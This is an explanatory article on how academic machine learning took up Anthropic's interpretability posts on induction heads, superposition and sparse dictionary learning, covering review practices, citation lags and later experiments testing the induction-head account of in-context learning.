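# How academic machine learning took up superposition, induction heads and sparse dictionary learning from Anthropic's web posts

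## How the posts were published and how uptake can be measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, publishes much of its work in this area on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The site began in December 2021 and has no referees. Superposition, induction heads and sparse dictionary learning became widely known through posts there. All three now appear in papers at the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, and in workshops and university courses.

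### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer contains an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

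*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the first paper on Anthropic's site, described these parts as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream. At any token, the residual stream is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. Each layer reads this sum and adds its own result to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

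Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of what it reads there, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. If x_j is the stream at position j, and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, then the head adds

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

to the stream at position i, where W_V and W_O are matrices that the model learns in training. The weights A settle where the head looks, and the two matrices settle what it copies from there. An attention block holds many heads, which run in parallel and whose outputs simply add up.

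Each neuron in the MLP takes a weighted sum of the stream at a single position and passes it through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually modelled as a direction in its activations. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated features, which makes a network harder to interpret than if each neuron matched one feature. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Sparse dictionary learning tries to recover the features by approximating each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, in the hope that each vector in the set corresponds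 to one feature. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reconstruct activations while keeping most hidden units at zero.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Anthropic's researchers proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning, in which a model uses material in its prompt to get better at a task or prediction without any change to its weights.

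*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that earlier interpretability papers had considered superposition, and connects it to compressed sensing in mathematics and population codes in neuroscience.

### From a web journal to a company website

Distill was an online machine learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021 and specialised in interactive articles. An editor first considered each ordinary submission, then chose outside reviewers, whose reviews were made public when the article was published. The Circuits thread, which Distill started in March 2020, had a looser process. It opened with *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI on reading algorithms out of the weights of vision networks. Researchers could suggest further articles in an open Slack channel. The thread's previous authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved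 editor stepped in only when they disagreed. Distill asked readers to treat the content as early-stage exploratory research, and compared the format to a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of collected essays.

So the informality is older than Anthropic's site. It seems fair to call the original thread either blog posts or journal articles. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) call it a series of blog posts in *Mechanistic?*, their history of the term that Olah coined and first used publicly in the thread. Distill, however, gave the thread a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals attach to their articles.

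On 2 July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a pause, which later became indefinite. Its volunteer editors were burnt out. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams and prose, and then had to accept or reject the work they had mentored. Critics also objected that the journal published too many articles by its own editors. In the editorial, which Olah helped to draft, the editors added that they no longer believed, as Distill's founders had, that a journal's stamp would win academic credit for unusual formats. They thought more liberal institutions took good articles seriously whatever the venue, while the stamp did not persuade more conservative ones. They expected most papers to do better as self-published work, with authors asking colleagues for comments before release. They argued that this informal review is often faster and more useful than formal review,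 because authors have a reason to hurry it along and reviewers want to help someone they know.

The Transformer Circuits Thread followed that advice less than six months later. Several of the Circuits researchers had moved to Anthropic and switched from vision models to language models. They explain on the Thread's front page that they would previously have submitted to Distill, but were making a website instead because Distill was on hiatus. Distill's editors had recommended one-off websites partly for their neutrality, since an article on one organisation's blog can look as if it belongs mainly to that organisation. The Thread lacks this neutrality because it carries one company's research programme.

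The site carries several kinds of writing, which warrant different degrees of trust. Full papers are long articles with an author list, a related-work section and a suggested citation. Notes are shorter and sometimes purely practical, such as a description of Garcon, the team's internal software for probing large models. Regular updates bundle short results, some of which are early versions of later papers and others minor points that the team never expects to write up. In January 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asked readers to give the results no more weight than a colleague's brief, informal remarks at a lab meeting, and not to read them as a mature paper. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) repeated the request word for word.

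One experiment from the May 2026 update illustrates the scale of the work reported. To find which of several similar-looking features would change a model's answer when suppressed, researchers assembled ten groups of three to five candidates and had a Claude model rank the candidates in each group. With the standard descriptions of each feature, the average normalised rank of the right candidate was 0.446, where 0 is perfect. Adding information about which later features each candidate connects to improved this to 0.355. A result from ten groups is reasonable to share with colleagues, but it is weak evidence for a general claim. A paper that cites an update as an established finding claims more for it than the researchers were willing to claim.

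The full papers can be cautious too. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe their evidence about large models as preliminary and indirect. However, their suggested citation puts "Transformer Circuits Thread" in the journal field, so anyone who copies it makes an unrefereed web page look like a journal article.

### Invited comments and refereeing

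Some of the papers end with comments from outside researchers, a practice the site took from Distill. In a comment on the induction heads paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group had found induction heads in its own two-layer models. The group also replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The idealised version of the supporting head, which attends to the previous token, recovered 99% of the performance lost by deleting that head. A simple idealised version of the induction head itself recovered about 65%, and a rule that matches longer patterns added another 10%. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the paper's criterion to public models and found candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

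The superposition paper drew more responses, including replications from Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the smallest version of the toy model exactly and found a type of solution that the paper's authors say they had not realised was possible.

This is more work than many conference referees do, since they seldom rerun experiments, but it differs from refereeing. The authors chose the commentators, and for the superposition paper they had already discussed preliminary results with them. The comments are signed and accompany a paper that the authors had decided to publish anyway. Sceptics who weren't invited don't appear on the page, so favourable comments there are weak evidence of how the field as a whole received the work.

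The practice has moved somewhat closer to peer review. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) responds to a paper that compares part of Claude's processing to a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop that theory, had several rounds of exchange with one of the paper's authors while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their queries. In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information that the theory predicts. The authors then added analyses relevant to that objection. Dehaene and Naccache thus influenced the paper much as good referees would, although they had no power to reject it.

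Corrections after publication are another safeguard. Elhage and colleagues discovered that a library they had written for their first paper computed the wrong quantity. The bug affected one diagram and made the two-layer model look simpler than it was. In fact, two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The page now shows the original and corrected plots together. Referees who had only the text would probably have missed the bug.

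At NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, authors submit by a fixed deadline and several reviewers assess each paper without knowing who wrote it. ICML tells its reviewers to check correctness as well as merit, and in 2026 it allowed three rounds of discussion: a rebuttal, a reply from the reviewer and a final response from the authors. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and discussion. ICLR says the chair must consider the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and the chair's own assessment, so scores alone don't decide acceptance. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) says that the chairs' judgement largely determines the programme. These conferences are archival, meaning that acceptance counts as formal publication. In 2025 NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its main-track submissions.

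Peer review is not always anonymous in practice, because a team that has already put its results on its own website can hardly hide from a reviewer who follows the field. ICLR (2026) also reported that during that year's discussion period someone extracted and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of submissions, and that reports of threats and attempted collusion followed at once. Acceptance is evidence that a few independent people examined a paper and that one of them could have said no, but it doesn't certify that the result is right.

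Researchers can also publish on arXiv or at a workshop, two options between a web post and a conference paper. arXiv is a public server for preprints, which are papers released before or without refereeing. Its moderators screen submissions but don't referee them. Posting there adds a permanent copy with dated versions, in a place where academics already look. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conferences. Most are non-archival, so authors can present early work there and later submit a fuller version to a main conference. Workshop papers therefore show sooner than the main proceedings that an idea has reached the conference community, but they usually get a lighter review.

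### Lags, outcomes and the word "academic"

A lag is the time from a web post to a stated later event. Four of them are useful here:

- The arXiv lag runs to the day the authors put a copy of the post on arXiv.
- The preprint lag runs to the first independent preprint, meaning one by people outside the team that wrote the post, which takes up the idea as part of its own work.
- The refereed lag runs to the first main-conference paper that does the same.
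- The course lag runs to the first university course that teaches the idea.

Anthropic posted the induction heads paper, for example, on 8 March 2022, and Olsson and colleagues submitted it to arXiv on 24 September 2022, an arXiv lag of 200 days. Until then, people could cite only the web version. The arXiv copy gives March as the publication date and recommends reading the web version instead.

The term "induction head" appeared in the December 2021 paper, 76 days before the broad claim about in-context learning in large models came in March. A later paper's lag should therefore be counted from December if it only borrows the term and from March if it examines the claim. The publication date can also be too late a starting point. Redwood was already working on toy models of polysemanticity when the superposition paper came out, and had seen preliminary results, so a quick follow-up from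 Redwood would be weak evidence of how fast a group without advance knowledge could have picked up the idea.

Part of the lag between a post and the refereed papers that take it up comes from conference schedules. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR accepted submissions until 24 September 2025 and aimed to announce decisions by late January, four months later. The lag can reasonably be measured to submission, acceptance or the meeting, and these dates can be more than half a year apart, so a figure for the lag means little unless the endpoint is given.

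Lags measure how quickly papers took up an idea, but not how they used it. A paper adopts an idea if it uses the term and the claim roughly as the post did. It reframes the idea if it keeps the term but changes what the term refers to, for example from a component found in a trained model to a synthetic task. It tests the idea if it runs an experiment or proves a result that could have counted against the claim. A paper can do more than one of these, and a citation count does not distinguish them.

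Anthropic's researchers also reframed their own concept of an induction head. Olsson and colleagues admit that the 2021 paper was vague about the definition, and for large models they switched to one based on behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time, and must raise that token's probability. A later author who writes "induction head" may mean this behaviour or the two-head circuit of the 2021 paper, and the two need not coincide.

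Measuring academic uptake also requires deciding who counts as an academic. Sorting papers by employer works badly, because researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic regularly write refereed conference papers, often with university co-authors. The superposition post itself lists Harvard among its affiliations. Sorting by venue is cleaner, but it counts a company's NeurIPS paper as academic uptake even when its authors used to work with the people who wrote the post. Saphra and Wiegreffe instead sort by professional background, asking whether a paper's lead authors came from AI safety or from the older community that studied language models at computational linguistics conferences. For measuring uptake, it is probably most workable to classify papers as academic by venue and to assess their independence from Anthropic separately. Independence can also be hard to judge. Neel Nanda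 was an author of both the 2021 framework paper and the induction heads paper. In 2026 he led the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and Anthropic invited him to comment on its global workspace paper as an outside expert. His commentary, published alongside that of Dehaene and colleagues, includes an independent replication.

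## Induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning

Several groups outside Anthropic have tested the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Their experiments largely confirm that the mechanism exists, but whether it matters as much as Anthropic's researchers proposed depends a great deal on how in-context learning is defined.

### The induction circuit

Take the five tokens "Ada Byron wrote . Ada". "Byron" is a good guess for the sixth, and a transformer with two attention layers can arrive at it in three steps:

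1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "Byron" back to "Ada" and writes a copy of "Ada" into the residual stream at "Byron". The stream there now also records which token came before.
2. In the second layer, at the second "Ada", an induction head compares the current token with these records. The record at "Byron" matches, so the head attends to "Byron".
3. The head copies "Byron" into the stream at the current position, which makes "Byron" more probable as the next token.

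The procedure needs two layers because of how a head computes its attention weights. It multiplies the stream by two further learned matrices to get a query, W_Q · x_i, at the current position i, and a key, W_K · x_j, at each position j up to i. The dot product of query and key is the score for that pair of positions, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights A_ij that add up to 1. Elhage and colleagues described where a head attends and what it copies by two separate matrices, each of which relates tokens to tokens. For a head in the first layer, the two matrices are:

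query-key circuit: W_Eᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · W_E

output-value circuit: W_U · W_O · W_V · W_E

W_E gives each token its starting vector. W_U turns the final stream into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Each entry in the query-key circuit is the head's attention score for a pair of tokens, one current and one earlier in the text. Each entry in the output-value circuit is how much attending to one token changes another token's logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each circuit is a matrix of about 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read, but researchers can look up the largest.

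In a one-layer model, the query-key circuit compares only the two tokens themselves. The score between "Ada" and "Byron" can't depend on what came before "Byron", so the model can't form an induction head. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models instead learn cruder rules about three tokens, such as making "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". A head stores where it attends separately from what it predicts, so one that learns both rules must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. In the one-layer model they examined, 10 of 12 heads mainly copied earlier tokens to places where they were plausible, a primitive form of in-context learning.

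In the second layer, the keys can include what first-layer heads have written. Elhage and colleagues call this key composition. If P is the product W_O · W_V for the previous-token head, and t_i is a vector that marks which token stands at position i, then the score between positions i and j gains the term

t_iᵀ · (W_Eᵀ · W_Qᵀ · W_K · P · W_E) · t_(j−1)

The term depends on the token before position j. If the matrix in brackets gives high values when the two tokens match, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

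The 2021 paper tested this account in the weights of a two-layer model. A matrix that matches or copies tokens tends to have positive eigenvalues, because it takes in some weighted group of tokens and raises the score of that same group. All the suspected induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching and the copying matrix. The researchers had picked these heads because they read heavily from the previous-token head, which doesn't determine the sign of the eigenvalues. The heads also attended to the right places in a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where they couldn't rely on ordinary patterns of language.

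For larger models, Olsson and colleagues relied on scores computed from a head's behaviour. The prefix-matching score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token an induction head should attend to. They measured it on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. In the simplest case, where a block of n tokens occurs twice, the score is the average of A_(i, i−n+1) over the positions i in the second copy. The copying score, from −1 to 1, measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

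A high score does not show which circuit produced it. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second method that produces the same behaviour without a previous-token head. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then shifts that position forward by one.

### What the 2022 post claimed

Literal copying could hardly explain everything that large models do with a prompt, so the hypothesis of March 2022 included a looser version of the rule. In this version, a head finds earlier tokens similar to the current one and raises the probability of tokens similar to those that followed them. A head that matched English words with their French equivalents could help translate a sentence. Olsson and colleagues proposed that these broader circuits perform most in-context learning in large transformers.

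They measured in-context learning through the model's loss. The loss at a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in units called nats, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Their in-context learning score is

Loss(500th token) − Loss(50th token)

averaged over many texts. The more negative the score, the more the model has gained from the extra context. The two positions were a somewhat arbitrary choice, but other positions led to the same conclusions.

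The evidence came from 34 transformers, each trained once. Most were small models of one to six layers, some with MLPs and some with attention only. Six larger ones had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. The team had 200 snapshots from the training of each small model but only 14 or 15 from each large one.

The argument starts from timing. In every model with more than one layer, the gain from context jumped early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means that, on a geometric average over texts, the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. The coincidence across so many models is striking, but a common cause could produce it.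 Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make both induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible. With only 15 snapshots, the match in timing is also weaker evidence.

A second argument comes from changing the architecture. In "smeared key" models, each key is a learned mixture of the key at its own position and the one before:

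k_j → s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1), with s between 0 and 1

The change lets a single layer find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. One-layer models with this change went through the jump in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Because the change gives a head just the information that induction requires, these results make it less likely that some other factor causes both induction heads and the jump in small models. They don't show how much other mechanisms contribute to in-context learning in larger models.

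The third and strongest argument relies on ablation, switching off part of a model to see what gets worse. The team ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models, setting each head's output to zero while holding all attention patterns at their original values. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning, as measured by the score, came from induction heads. For small models with MLPs, the researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because in-context learning can also arise from interactions between attention and MLP layers. They ran no ablations on the large models, which would have required much more computation.

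For the large models, the fourth argument consists of examples. The team looked at three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that met the behavioural definition and also did something more abstract or useful. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, and its prefix-matching score was 0.94. The translation head's copying score was only 0.20, perhaps because later layers had to process its output further. These examples show that heads that copy random tokens can also do other things, but three selected heads are not enough to show how much of a model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

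The last two arguments extend the small-model results by analogy. The circuit, as worked out from the weights of small models, could in principle match abstract features instead of exact tokens. And the training curves of large models resemble those of small ones, so the simplest guess is that the same mechanism is at work. Olsson and colleagues warn that behaviour can change with scale and that larger models have room for other combinations of heads, which might form at the same time. They graded their own evidence as follows:

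| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

When the post appeared, only correlational evidence supported the claim that made it famous, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

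### Why induction heads form abruptly

Two peer-reviewed papers examined the sudden jump during training rather than how much in-context learning induction heads explain. Both used small networks and artificial tasks.

Earlier work had found that a model's training data influence whether it learns to use the prompt or stores answers in its weights. Natural language favours both through properties such as words that occur in bursts, a large vocabulary and a steep drop in frequency from common to rare words. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (ICLR 2024), reproduced these effects in a minimal attention-only network. Reddy followed the circuit's formation with progress measures, which track quantities inside the network as performance improves. Such measures can suggest which part of the circuit the rest depends on, but they are correlational.

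Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened during training instead. They trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on sequences of two images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The network had to predict the third image's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so it had to use the context rather than memorise them.

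For a long time the network chose one of the two labels in its context but was right only half the time. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The network also worked on classes and pairs of labels it had not seen in training, which indicates it had learned a general match-and-copy procedure.

To find out what caused the sudden rise, Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the computation, meaning that they fixed those parts at their ideal values from the start and let the network learn the rest. Their reasoning was that several parts may each improve smoothly on their own, while none of them reduces the loss much until the others work too. A toy version has a loss of

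½ Σ_ijk (a*_i · b*_j · c*_k − a_i · b_j · c_k)²

where a, b and c are the vectors to learn and the starred vectors are their targets. When all three start small, progress is slow at first and then sudden. Fix two of them at their targets and the third learns along a smooth exponential curve.

The transformer behaved similarly. Giving it perfect attention to the previous token barely changed the shape of the loss curve. Supplying the whole first-layer computation shortened the sudden drop from about 200,000 training steps to about 75,000. When the network had to learn only the copying step, the loss fell smoothly instead. From such comparisons, Singh and colleagues identified three interacting subcircuits: one that attends to the previous token and carries it forward, one that matches the query with the right key, and one that copies the label to the output. Researchers had often proposed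 the first two. Copying was a separate cause of delay, although it had seemed easy by comparison. More classes slowed the learning of matching, and more labels slowed the learning of copying.

The same experiments show how ablation can mislead. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the strongest head alone reached about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven without it. Someone who removed heads one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered. Olsson and colleagues had noted the same risk, which applies to every later study that infers a component's importance from the effect of removing it.

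These results support much of the 2022 account of how induction heads form. They can't show how much of a language model's in-context learning the heads explain, because the task is designed so that induction is enough to solve it. The correct label is always in the prompt, so a network can succeed by finding and copying it. Singh and colleagues also measure an induction head's strength by its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one, rather than by the prefix-matching score on random text. Their paper therefore treats the induction head as the solution to a synthetic classification task.

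### Function vectors and few-shot learning

Most researchers who write about in-context learning mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several examples of a task, such as country names with their capitals, and the model has to complete a new one. The answer often isn't in the prompt. An induction head that copies literally can't complete "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" because "Lima" doesn't appear earlier. An induction head could help only by matching and promoting something more abstract than specific tokens.

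Some early ablation results nevertheless favoured induction heads. Bansal and colleagues (ACL 2023) studied a model with 66 billion parameters, and a July 2024 preprint by Crosbie and Shutova called induction heads essential for pattern matching in in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports that both papers found a significant drop in few-shot accuracy without these heads. The question was whether the drop came from induction or from something else the same heads did.

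In 2023 two groups found that a model condenses the task in a few-shot prompt into a compact vector. When researchers add this vector to another run, the model performs the task even when the new prompt has no useful examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), by Todd and colleagues, traced these vectors to particular attention heads in models including GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On few-shot prompts, the most influential heads attended to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. On repeated random tokens, however, several heads with a relatively high causal effect did not show the induction pattern. Todd and colleagues concluded that induction heads help form the vectors, but that other kinds of heads contribute too.

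Yin and Steinhardt, both at UC Berkeley, compared the two kinds of head directly. They studied 12 open models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. To find induction heads, they measured attention on 50 random tokens repeated once, a close relative of Anthropic's prefix-matching score. To find function-vector heads, they followed Todd and colleagues:

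1. They ran the model on normal prompts for a task and averaged each head's output.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, which destroyed the information about the task.
3. They replaced one head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from the normal prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

The rise is the head's function-vector score. Yin and Steinhardt computed it on 26 tasks and used 19 others to test the effect of removing heads. Each prompt contained ten examples.

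The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The scores were still correlated. In most models, the leading function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the top 10% or 20% of induction heads is likely to remove many function-vector heads as well.

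When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, consistent with the earlier papers. But when they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads in place, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the leading induction heads still caused a large drop. The difference between the effects of removing the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the effects were similar.

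One objection is that this design credits function vectors with the effect of any head that does both jobs. Olsson and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if it copied random sequences, whatever else it did, and their most interesting examples were heads that also had a more abstract role. Protecting the function-vector heads removes such heads from the comparison. I think the objection has some force, but less than it may seem to.

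In seven of the models, no head was in the top group on both scores, so the protected heads in those models were not among the strongest induction heads by the behavioural test.

In the seven Pythia models, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads emerged and kept rising afterwards. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined, but no function-vector head turned into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads might always combine induction with something else, but that fits poorly with the damage done by removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores. Removing induction heads during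 training, much as Singh and colleagues clamped parts of their network, would test the stepping-stone idea better than removing them afterwards.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

The 2022 post and the few-shot experiments measured different things, though both were called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues described both meanings and acknowledged that few-shot learning had received more attention. They chose falling loss because it is more general and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but noted that it fails to isolate specific behaviours.

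"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that, after the early jump, its in-context learning score was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicted every token better, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which come before the stretch of text the score covers. Since the score barely differs between a tiny model and a large one, it is unlikely to track the ability to pick up a new task from examples, which drew wide attention only with GPT-3.

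Yin and Steinhardt tested the difference by computing both measures on the same models. They call the loss-based one "token-loss difference" and recommend keeping the term "in-context learning" for few-shot performance. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of the few-shot result. But the gap shrank as models grew, and in the smallest models removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. These experiments therefore don't show that induction heads account for most of the effect, even on Anthropic's preferred measure.

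The findings about the circuit, its abrupt formation and its causal role in small attention-only models have held up well. There is also good evidence that induction heads help somewhat larger models benefit from long contexts. The evidence counts against the stronger interpretation, adopted by many later papers, that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in fully trained models with a billion or more parameters. It is still unclear whether they account for most in-context learning, as measured by loss, in large models. Olsson and colleagues thought their case was stronger for the moment of the jump than for the end of training, and the Pythia results suggest they were right to be cautious.

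### How long the tests took

The lags below run from the post of March 2022.

| Work | Main subject | First date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | Ablation at 66 billion parameters | July 2023, at ACL | 16 months |
| *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* | Heads that carry task information | October 2023, preprint | 19 months |
| Reddy | Data and abrupt learning | December 2023, preprint | 21 months |
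| Singh and colleagues | Clamping during training | April 2024, preprint | 25 months |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Ablation and pattern matching | July 2024, preprint | 28 months |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Induction against function-vector heads | February 2025, preprint | 35 months |

The first date for Bansal and colleagues is a conference date, so the work was older and the lag isn't strictly comparable with the others. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* reached the ICML proceedings in the same year as its preprint. The concept also entered refereed work through a study of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, which Wang and colleagues published at ICLR 2023. Singh and colleagues list them among those who investigated induction circuits further. Researchers evidently borrowed the term more quickly than they separated induction from the mechanism it correlates with, which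 took almost three years.

Olsson and colleagues thank Jacob Steinhardt for correspondence that clarified their thinking, and Yin and Steinhardt thank Neel Nanda, an author of the 2022 post, for feedback on their paper, which challenges the post's usual interpretation. Although this contact doesn't weaken the challenge, it means the exchange took place partly within one research community.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, still uses the original account. It presents induction heads as a case study and describes how they depend on previous-token heads. It cites ablations as evidence that induction heads causally support in-context learning in the attention-only model, where the 2022 evidence was strongest.

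## Induction heads as a problem for theory and architecture design

Other researchers took up a small task with a known answer from the 2022 post, rather than its claim about large models. If a sequence contains "Ada Byron" and later "Ada", the right continuation is "Byron". A short program can generate any number of such sequences to test a network. Designers of new architectures used tasks of this kind to find out what their networks lacked, and theorists used them to prove what transformers can compute and how they learn to do so through training. The term "induction head" came to mean several different things in this work.

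### Testing architectures without attention

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models (SSMs) are cheaper because they carry forward a summary of fixed size. At token i, an SSM updates a state x from the input u and reads off an output y:

x_i = A · x_(i−1) + B · u_i

y_i = C · x_i + D · u_i

In 2022, state space models still predicted language worse than transformers. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two synthetic tasks to investigate why. Their induction head task uses sequences of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 20. A special marker appears once in the sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed its first appearance. In associative recall, the sequence lists keys and values, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", and ends with one of the keys, and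 the model has to output that key's value. If the key is "a", the answer is 2.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of two-layer models on both tasks and the perplexity on web text of 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
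| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | |
| S4D (an SSM) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (an SSM) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

The older SSMs use the same matrices at every step, so the influence of an earlier token depends only on how long ago it occurred. Such a layer can't hold on to a token because it came after the marker. Fu and colleagues concluded that SSMs lacked two abilities, remembering what follows a particular event and comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed the H3 layer to supply both:

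Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

Q, K and V are three learned projections of the input, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The shift SSM keeps the last few inputs, so the previous token is available. Multiplying by V lets a value through only if the right key came just before it. The diagonal SSM stores that value, and multiplying by Q outputs it when the key appears again. This is close to the circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in transformers, but it doesn't use attention.

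Fu and colleagues treat the induction head as a task that a network can pass or fail regardless of its internal mechanism. The task is narrower than the behaviour it is named after, because a network can pass by remembering what follows a single marker, whereas Olsson and colleagues required a head to match any repeated token, even in random text. The associative recall task seems closer to the original idea. Fu and colleagues also cite the 2022 post for the view that the ability to solve variants of these tasks accounts for most in-context learning in transformers, but the post's hypothesis was about attention heads, not performance on such tasks.

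The tasks were nevertheless a useful, if rough, guide to design. The layer built to solve them nearly closed the gap with transformers on real text, but Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks and slightly better on web text. Keeping attention in two of the twelve layers lowered the Gated State Spaces model's perplexity to 19.8, almost level with the equivalent H3 hybrid at 19.6, and both hybrids beat the pure transformer. A perfect score on the induction task also did not bring strong few-shot learning. Given three examples per task on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a pure H3 model averaged 43.9, against 47.2 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size, and 53.7 for the H3 hybrid.

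The H3 preprint is dated 28 December 2022, 295 days after the induction heads post, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2023. Architecture researchers took up the claim at about the same time as Bansal and colleagues, who had posted their preprint, an ablation study of a 66-billion-parameter model, ten days earlier.

*Mamba* (2023), which Tri Dao of the H3 team co-wrote, goes a step further and calls induction heads "a simple task". The Mamba architecture is an SSM whose update depends on the current input, so it can choose which tokens to keep. Its designers trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 16, and then tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

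| Model | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with xPos position encoding | 100.0 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 | 7.0 | 7.8 | out of memory |
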